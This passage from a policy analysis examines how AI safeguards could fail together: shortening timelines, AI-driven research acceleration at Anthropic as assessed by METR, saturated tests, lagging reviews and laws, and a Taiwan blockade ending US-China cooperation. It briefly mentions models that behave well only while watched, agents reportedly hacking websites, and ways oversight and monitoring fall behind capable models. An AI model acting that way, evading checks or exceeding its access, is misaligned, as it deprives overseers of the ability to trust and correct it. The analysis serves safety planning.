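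Governments could save one to nearly two years by having engineers develop monitoring equipment now instead of waiting for the treaty. The equipment and the treaty could then both be ready within 21 to 24 months, rather than the 33 to 45 months the two steps would take in sequence. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports progress on one part of this work, modifying data centers so that they can run existing models but not train new ones, though more remains to be done. Engineers would still have to install the equipment, and the two governments would have to trace the chips and move them to licensed sites.

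A deliberate slowdown would push back the date itself. Lifland and colleagues would like the companies to pause first and the governments to negotiate afterward. The companies could pause before any of the equipment was ready, and each month would give more time to build the slower safeguards. But none of the companies could yet properly check that the others had stopped.

Safeguards that arrive late may still help. For example, monitoring equipment could be useful even if it arrived six months after a superhuman AI researcher, because such a researcher is not yet superintelligence. How useful it was would depend on how quickly the researcher improved its successors.

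### What do people do when they think time is short?

If timelines suddenly shorten, the engineers building safeguards may rush. One such safeguard is a device that monitors whether two governments are keeping an AI agreement. Engineers who have one year to build a device that should take two will probably cut testing first, since the device may appear to work without it. A flawed device could be worse than none, because everyone would know if monitoring were missing, but both governments would trust the flawed readings while one of them trained a forbidden model.

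Shorter timelines may also make governments race harder. A year of talks is a short delay if decisive AI is ten years away, but a government that thinks it is a year away may fear losing everything by waiting. Theft becomes more attractive too, because a stolen model is useful immediately and a new chip factory isn't. Lifland and colleagues think that if a developer trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights. Shorter timelines could instead lead China to negotiate, if its leaders conclude that they can't catch up. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether they think they can steal the technology.

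Funders and researchers have a reason to move to projects that can finish soon, but they can easily overdo it. The following numbers are invented. A quick project cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and will be ready whatever happens. A slow project of the same cost cuts it by 5 points, but only if dangerous AI arrives after 2030. If p is the chance that it does:

Expected benefit of the slow project = 5 × p points

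The slow project is the better choice whenever p, the chance that dangerous AI does not arrive by 2030, is above 20 percent. If the chance of dangerous AI by 2030 is 75 percent, the slow project's expected benefit is 1.25 points, compared with 1 point for the quick project. If the chance is 90 percent, the slow project's expected benefit falls to half a point and the quick project is better.

Dropping the slow safeguards may replace a shared dependence on time with a shared dependence on honesty. A disclosure law, a company's promise to pause and an agreement without inspections are quick to put in place because nobody has to build a way to check them thoroughly. A developer or government that decided to cheat could therefore get around several of them at once.

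### Can urgency speed up the safeguards?

Short timelines can also get people to act, though so far alarm about them has led to more proposals than restraint. By late November, thezvi's weekly roundup, *AI #196*, reported that US senators had called for action on AI. OpenAI had published figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the measure to help pace development. But it had also just released new versions of two of its models, Astra and Sol.

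Urgency can greatly shorten a project when money is the main obstacle. In 2020 the US government ordered COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished, and regulators authorized the first one within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. But scientists had already spent years working on related viruses and on the method behind the first vaccines. The monitoring equipment may be the safeguard most like the vaccines, since engineers know roughly what to build. More money would do less for a treaty, which needs two governments to agree.

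In September, before the forecasts changed, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. METR's report may have made a sweeping agreement more likely, but it also left less time to negotiate one.

### What does a plan lose if it assumes 2027 and is wrong?

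The most direct loss is the work the planners stopped. If they dropped security and alignment work in 2026 because it couldn't be finished by 2027, and dangerous AI then arrived in 2032, they would have lost six years of work on the safeguards that take longest to build. People might also take their warnings less seriously the second time.

A slowdown could also lose some of its value by starting too early. Plan A aims to finish the work that depends on the deal within a decade or two, in case the deal breaks down. Much of that work is alignment research by AIs about as good as top human experts. If governments stopped AI development well before such AIs existed, the deal could collapse before the AIs were available to help. A pause timed for 2027 would therefore need a way to resume development carefully.

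If planners assume they have until the mid-2030s and dangerous AI arrives in 2027, most of the safeguards won't exist and there may be no later chance to build them. Planning for too late a date is usually a more serious mistake than planning for too early a one, but that doesn't justify planning only for 2027. Before the November update, Scott Alexander gave a 25 percent chance in *My AI Opinions* that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. Even if the new evidence moved all his dates several years earlier, the range would still be too wide for a single deadline.

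In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a threshold rather than a deadline. The US government would decide in advance what level of automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous research. They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they think their approach will be impossible without preparation now. So they recommend measures, including work on verification technology, that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely. They also fear that, without preparation, a public backlash could lead to crude policies such as broad bans on new data centers.

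A threshold works whether the danger comes in 2027 or 2035, but only if the government can tell when a company has crossed it. A government that relied on whatever access companies chose to give, as METR had to, could miss the moment when it needed to act.

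## What happens if automated AI research makes capabilities jump?

A safeguard that is ready on time can still fail if AI becomes too capable for it. Developers design their tests, security and supervision for models of a certain ability, and lawmakers write rules for today's models. If AI systems did much of the work of improving AI, a new model could exceed the limits of several of these measures within months. This could happen even if everyone kept their promises and every safeguard still worked on the models it was built for.

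### How does the feedback loop work?

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into three stages. He measures AI ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

1. More capable AI does more research work, and does it better.
2. The extra labor raises total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments.
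3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

He wants to know whether this loop would speed up over time even if computing power stayed the same.

Davidson has changed his mind a lot about how much AI contributes to research labor, because a moderate rise in the ECI recently brought a large rise in useful work. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, offers some support. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated from this that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him.

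Extra labor may not help much if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Some economists think a shortage of one input limits progress however much the other grows. Davidson thinks recent events rule out the strong form of this view, because more labor has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic without faster growth in computing power. But computing power could still run short later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs.

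More research effort also yields less if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Davidson is slightly more optimistic about these returns than he was, because some recent progress came from research getting easier, notably in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has reason to revise their estimate of these returns more, because something else must then have made research more productive.

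Some arithmetic shows when the loop sustains itself. Let a be the factor by which each improvement multiplies the speed of research, and b the factor by which the next improvement is harder. Then:

Time to the next improvement = (b ÷ a) × time the last one took

Suppose the first improvement takes 6 months and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast. These numbers are invented.

| Each improvement is harder than the last by a factor of | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
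|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 | 10.7 | 14.2 |

Progress accelerates only if a is larger than b. A shortage of computing power would lower a, so progress could stop accelerating. Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible. Even without acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think the world could handle that.

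### What did METR find inside Anthropic?

The best evidence on how far along the loop is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. They also saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

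Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only tasks with clear criteria for success. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

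Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

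The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, he argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that without that gain progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. If he is right, there is less reason to worry about the feedback loop, but a safeguard fitted to the previous model would still not be ready for the one-off gain.

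The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders can't evaluate that reply because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

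In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little of the work on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

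OpenAI's figures also describe researchers with strong assistants. In October, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March, according to the company's November report, *Research acceleration*. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent that involved launching them and 25 percent that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

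### What happens when models outgrow the tests?

METR's best-known test rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. For example, speeding up a piece of trading software took human programmers about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The test can't measure the best models precisely once they complete nearly all of its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of tasks lasting 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had promised extra precautions for any model that reached 24 hours, it could not have determined from this result whether to take them.

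On 20 November METR updated the test, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

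Harder tests take time to build because someone has to find out how long people need for each task. Cotra notes that METR has to guess these times more often for long tasks. METR also has limited capacity, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model well after its release or skip it. Scores can mislead even when a test isn't saturated. Rodriguez reports that METR has observed that AI's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, although AI is now solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

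A saturated test can disable several safeguards at once because it can give a slightly better model and a vastly better one the same score. A developer may use that score to decide whether to release a model, how closely to guard its weights and whether to tell a regulator. If the score doesn't reflect a jump in capabilities, all three decisions can be wrong.

### How much progress fits into a three-month review?

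A model can also cross a danger threshold between two checks. This may have happened with Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of research. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just under two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

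METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

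The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At least one finished after the August report came out.

In a hypothetical example, a developer builds enough margin into a safeguard for it to hold until models are five months ahead of today's, measured at the old pace of progress. The developer reviews the safeguard every three months and takes another month to finish each report.

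| Pace of progress | Progress after three months, in months at the old pace | Progress when the report is ready | Margin runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 | 4 | 5 months |
| 1.3 times | 3.9 | 5.2 | 3.8 months |
| 2 times | 6 | 8 | 2.5 months |
| 3 times | 9 | 12 | 1.7 months |

At the old pace, the report arrives a month before the margin runs out. At twice the pace, the margin runs out two weeks before the review starts. To finish the report in time, the developer would have to start the review after six weeks. That schedule would work only if the pace then held steady. If it rose evenly from two to four times the old pace during the three months, models would gain nine months of progress instead of six.

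By the same arithmetic, METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic covered as much progress as about five months would have at the old pace. Developers could instead hold a review whenever a test score rises by a set amount, but that requires a test that hasn't saturated.

A threshold can also be set too high. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before AI fully automates it. If a developer waited for full automation before acting, much of the danger might already have arrived.

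### Security, oversight and law

Anthropic planned to have much stronger security, including protection against the world's best-resourced hackers, by the time it crossed its threshold. When it announced that it had crossed the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised new security measures in the coming weeks. Those measures may be strong enough, but a plan that ties security to a threshold fails if the company reaches the threshold before the security is ready.

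Attackers also get better tools. Mythos has found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A company that protected its model weights against the hackers of 2025 may now face hackers with similar tools. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but they have to install every patch, while an attacker needs only one flaw they missed.

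Encryption may be a particularly dangerous shared dependency. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that US security agencies and a group of large technology companies have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in code-breaking and hacking. He was still waiting for details, so it isn't clear how much AI had to do with it. If AI learned to break widely used encryption, it could expose model weights to theft and also undermine Plan A's option of chips that stop working without a code from a rival country, which presumably depends on encryption too.

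Human oversight has problems of both quantity and quality. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. Staff time on safety and alignment took from January to September to rise 77 percent. Dollars of AI use and weeks of human work are different measures, and not all AI output needs checking. But if both trends continued, each person would soon have far more AI work to supervise.

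Quality is harder to fix by hiring. METR's staff could dismiss model-designed evaluations because the staff know more about evaluations than the models do. If a model became better at the job, they could no longer be sure whether a strange design was a mistake or an improvement. AI overseers could keep up with the volume, but people would then have to decide whether to trust them.

Laws change more slowly than any of these measures. California's SB53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. If METR is right that faster growth in compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, models could become much more capable without crossing these thresholds, and their developers' legal duties would stay the same.

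Smaller developers could also escape the thresholds. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in a year with 10²⁶, California's threshold. If algorithms improved twice as fast, that would take six months. The largest developers would stay covered because they keep using more computation. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

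### Why might a jump not happen?

The pace of progress can double without a jump in capabilities, and there are good reasons to think progress will stay gradual. Computing power may become the limit once AI has done most of what extra labor can do. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. This suggests they don't yet see computing power as the only thing holding them back, although answers to hypothetical questions are often unreliable.

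AI's uneven abilities are a second obstacle. If AI does part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

Speed of research = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

Research can be at most twice as fast when people still do half the work, and at most five times as fast when they do a fifth. OpenAI's 25 percent success rate on some kinds of code and METR's results on judgment both suggest that a substantial human share remains. Naam would add that real work is messier than any benchmark. But if the human share fell from 20 to 5 percent, the limit would rise from 5 times to 20 times. Uneven abilities therefore make a jump less likely now, but a later jump could be very abrupt if AI learned the last few skills in quick succession.

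Several measurements would show whether the sceptics are right. If computing power is the limit, AI's share of the research work should keep growing while the pace of progress levels off. If judgment is the limit, models should keep improving at coding while METR's staff continue to reject the evaluations those models design. In a self-sustaining feedback loop, progress would keep accelerating without faster growth in computing power. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publish such indicators. For now, outsiders can't check whether computing power is the limit at Anthropic, because the company redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

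## What would a Taiwan crisis or another great-power conflict do?

A conflict between great powers could defeat several safeguards even if AI progress stayed on schedule. The clearest example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off most of the world's new AI chips and probably end most cooperation between Washington and Beijing within weeks. The chip shortage would slow AI down, which helps the safeguards that need time, but the loss of cooperation would hurt those that need inspectors, shared information or a joint slowdown.

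### How much advanced chipmaking is still in Taiwan?

People often put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at about 90 percent. Mint's *India must increase investment in research and development* gives "nearly 90%" without a source. The figure probably comes from a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, which found that Taiwan had 92 percent of the capacity to make the smallest chips in 2019. It is now somewhat out of date. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's main AI chips, began producing chips in Arizona in late 2024. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung brought out 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, before TSMC did.

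The market research firm TrendForce uses a wider definition of "advanced" that includes chips several generations old. Its *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) gives Taiwan 66 percent of world advanced capacity in 2024, South Korea 11 percent, the United States 10 percent and China 9 percent. It forecasts that Taiwan's share will fall to 55 percent by 2027. *US on track for 22% of advanced node manufacturing by 2030* (2025) reports that a year later TrendForce expected a slower shift, with Taiwan still at 58 percent in 2030. That article gives TrendForce's estimate of the American share in 2030 as 22 percent, but a SemiMedia article gives it as 28 percent.

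TSMC's second Arizona factory should start high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027. But the company is developing 13 facilities in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). C.C. Wei, its chief executive, once planned for six Arizona factories to provide 30 percent of the company's capacity for the newest chips. UDN's *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊 法人看好「技術領先、贏者全拿」優勢* reports that he now considers this hard to achieve because Taiwan is expanding faster and Arizona has labor shortages and air-pollution rules. In UDN's *SEMI美洲總裁：美最先進半導體占比至2030年代末上看4成*, Joe Stockunas of the chip industry association SEMI is more hopeful about the United States, but he expects it to reach 40 percent of the most advanced capacity only around the end of the 2030s. Plan A's scenario has superintelligence arriving soon after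 then.

The Arizona factories also depend on Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins an AI chip's processor to its memory. When TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, it still had to send them to Taiwan to be packaged. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* gives 2028 as the opening date for a packaging site run by TSMC's American contractor, Amkor, and 2029 for TSMC's own. Intel also offers packaging in the United States, though customers would probably have to adapt their chips to use it. Until the Amkor and TSMC sites open, the Arizona factories are in much the same position as the air-cooled generators at Fukushima Daiichi, which stayed dry but sent their current through switchgear that flooded.

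### Would a shortage of chips slow AI down?

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging any factories. Taiwan imports well over 90 percent of its energy and usually stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, and chip factories can't run through power cuts. But the chips already in data centers would keep working, so the effect on AI depends on how large the installed stock is compared with a year's deliveries.

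In this invented example, American companies have 100 units of computing power and expect to add 100 more in a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. Chinese companies have 10 units and expect to add 10, half of them from Chinese factories. The blockade lasts a year.

| | At the start | After a normal year | After a year's blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| China | 10 | 20 | 15 |
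| American advantage | 10 times | 10 times | 7.3 times |

A blockade would slow both the United States and China, but the United States would lose a larger share of its expected growth, so its advantage in chips would shrink. If China also relied on Taiwan for 90 percent of its new chips, the advantage would stay at 10 times. Anthropic's hope for an American lead of 12 to 24 months depends on a large chip advantage, so a blockade could weaken the safeguards that use that lead time even while it slowed everyone down. A three-month blockade would do less damage, reducing the American year-end chip total by only about 11 percent if the factories could restart at once.

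American companies could protect their research by serving fewer customers. Kokotajlo guesses that they use perhaps half of their computing power for research and training, or 100 units after a normal year in the example. If the government told them to raise that share to 80 percent during the blockade, they would have 88 units, only 12 percent less. A chip shortage also slows AI progress only to the extent that computing power limits it. If AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which Davidson considers possible, a blockade would delay dangerous models but not prevent them.

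Beijing could spread the shortage beyond Taiwan by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals in many magnets and machine parts. China does about 90 percent of the world's rare earth processing and makes 94 percent of the permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. It has suspended its export controls on rare earths until 10 January 2027, but if it restored them during a blockade, plants in Arizona and Korea might struggle too. TSMC has begun looking at equipment that uses fewer rare earths, according to a Reuters report that Observer cites, but the talks with suppliers are preliminary. China would also suffer heavily, because it imports much of its oil by sea and needs foreign machines to make advanced chips.

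The shortage would have mixed effects on chip tracking. Officials would have fewer new chips to register, but higher prices would reward smugglers, and China would have a strong reason to expand its own chip factories. The two governments could hardly share control of new chips, as Plan A proposes, while China was blockading Taiwan, which makes most of them.

### Do talks and inspections survive a crisis?

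In recent years China has twice suspended talks with the United States because of disputes over Taiwan. After Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. The climate talks resumed about three months later, but the military talks took more than a year. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, the previous November. Neither dispute involved fighting, so a blockade would presumably lead to deeper cuts in contact.

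Inspections can also stop for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Both sides paused the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States. President Putin suspended the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons, but the US State Department, in its report on 2024, could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit all year. The treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement that relied on inspectors in data centers would face the same problem if sanctions or closed airspace kept the inspectors from traveling.

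Some agreements have survived much worse. On 8 May 1972, Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbors, in effect blockading a Soviet ally. Eighteen days later, he and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two major arms control agreements in Moscow. New START inspections continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, including in January 2026, eight months after they bombarded each other. In that conflict, however, India suspended a river-sharing treaty that had survived several earlier wars.

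The arrangements that survived past crises mostly took little effort to keep and were useful to both sides whatever else was happening. India and Pakistan only have to exchange lists of nuclear sites, and neither gains if the other bombs a reactor by mistake. In 1972 the Soviet leaders wanted the arms agreements more than they wanted to punish Washington. Meetings between officials are the easiest thing to cancel, and a government can show displeasure by cancelling them without giving up much. This suggests a simple warning channel has a reasonable chance of lasting through a Taiwan crisis, but inspections inside data centers, which Plan A depends on much more, probably would not.

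### How far has the US–China AI channel got?

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not imply that it is about superintelligent AI. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge, but he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

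Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day, in a change from his earlier position, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start.

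At the same meeting, Xi warned that the United States had to handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious turbulence in relations, according to the Chinese account in RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). The same two leaders therefore control both the AI channel and the dispute most likely to close it.

The channel also lacks a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. Either side may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

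Even a willing government may have little to report. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that no federal law makes American AI companies tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes with no right to see the companies' most advanced models. Each country could fix this by adopting better domestic reporting rules, without the other's agreement.

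Verification is at an even earlier stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, describes three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. It is encouraging that Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together. But even before any crisis, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

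### Military pressure, security and sabotage

A war would make governments less willing to slow AI down. Trump told CBS News in November that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). That fear would be much stronger if American and Chinese warships were facing each other. A chip shortage could make governments more willing at first, since neither country would give up much by promising not to use chips it couldn't get, but the promise would be harder to keep once deliveries resumed.

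The armed forces would also want the best models sooner. The Defense Production Act lets a US president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If the government was willing to make that threat without a war over Taiwan, a company that wanted four more months to test a model during a blockade would be in a weak position. Commanders want weapons that work, so they might pay for more reliability tests, but those tests might not catch a model that behaved well only while people were watching.

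Theft of model weights would become more tempting, and the attackers' government would have less goodwill to lose by allowing it. But intelligence agencies would probably help companies defend themselves, and companies would be more willing to accept strict rules, so security might improve even as attacks increased. These rules would hurt other safeguards, because governments at war classify research. Plan A's public research logs would be hard to justify, and companies might exclude Chinese-born researchers, some of whom work on safety.

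Deterrence by sabotage would become more dangerous. The scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose needs each side to recognize an attack on a data center as a limited act against an AI project. During a blockade, the same attack could look like the first move in a wider war. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a certain kind of intrusion into a power grid is five times as likely if the other side has started an attack as if it hasn't. If p is the chance of an attack before anyone sees the intrusion, then afterward:

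P(attack) = 5p ÷ (5p + 1 − p)

The intrusion raises the chance to about 5 percent in a calm month, when p is 1 percent, and to 56 percent in a crisis, when p is 20 percent. A president might reasonably wait in the first case and retaliate in the second, even though the evidence is the same.

An AI system acting on its own could cause such an intrusion. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, warns that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The incident channel could be most valuable in such a case, but in a Taiwan crisis Beijing might already have closed it.

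A blockade could itself be a form of sabotage. If China's leaders thought they were about to lose the AI race, cutting off the chip supply would be one more reason to move against Taiwan. The economic and military risks would be enormous, so AI alone probably wouldn't decide the matter. But a sudden shortening of AI timelines could make a Taiwan crisis more likely, so planners shouldn't treat the two as independent.

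### Does the net effect help or hurt?

The effects would probably depend on when the crisis happened, so the table compares a blockade today with one in the mid-2030s, after a deal like Plan A has been working for some years. The entries are judgments rather than forecasts.

| What a blockade affects | Today | After years of a working deal |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | Large cut, which slows AI | Smaller cut compared with a larger installed stock |
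| Inspections | None to lose | Both sides lose their means of checking |
| Incident channel | Little to lose | Both sides lose warnings they have come to rely on |
| Willingness to slow down | Falls from a low level | Falls from a high level, and a race could restart |
| Lead over rivals | Shrinks if the United States loses more chips | Small already, because the deal let others catch up |
| Security of weights | More attacks and more protection | The same, but rivals already know the published methods |

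A blockade of Taiwan now might reduce the danger from AI for a year or two, because the chip shortage would be severe and there is little cooperation to destroy. A blockade in the 2030s looks worse for AI safety, because it would free a large stock of chips from an agreement that had limited their use.

If the deal broke down, Plan A would rely on each side's ability to disable the other's chips, either remotely or by seizing data centers built near its own borders. On 20 November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ, so for now only the remote option looks politically possible in Washington.

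Like a Taiwan crisis, a war in Korea would cause a chip shortage, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. A war between Russia and NATO would probably leave chip production in Asia running, unless it reached the Netherlands, where ASML builds the only machines that can print the smallest chips. Governments would still classify research and press companies for military models. A European war could therefore harm AI safety more than a Taiwan blockade of the same length, because it would create pressure to race without causing a chip shortage.

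### What would safer supply chains change?

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which calls protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI a shared endeavor. Five of the partners are in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia), and the others are Britain, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) covers ports, shipping terminals and transport networks as well as chips, and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation, but it doesn't specify what anyone would do in a blockade.

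Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but it did not sign the declaration, which never mentions Taiwan. A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Dutch participation would matter because ASML is based in the Netherlands.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan would protect hospitals, carmakers and phone companies as well as AI developers, and it would make the American lead in AI less vulnerable to a blockade. Some analysts worry that it would also weaken deterrence, because China would have less to lose by attacking and the United States would have less reason to defend the island. It would also make a blockade more dangerous for AI plans, because the talks and inspections would still end, but AI development would no longer slow down if chip factories were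 running in Arizona, Texas and Japan.

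## What if the AI systems that safeguards rely on cannot be trusted?

Many safeguards rely partly on AI, so a fault in the AI could weaken several of them at once. Even an AI that isn't hostile could cause this by being wrong in a way that the people and systems checking it don't notice.

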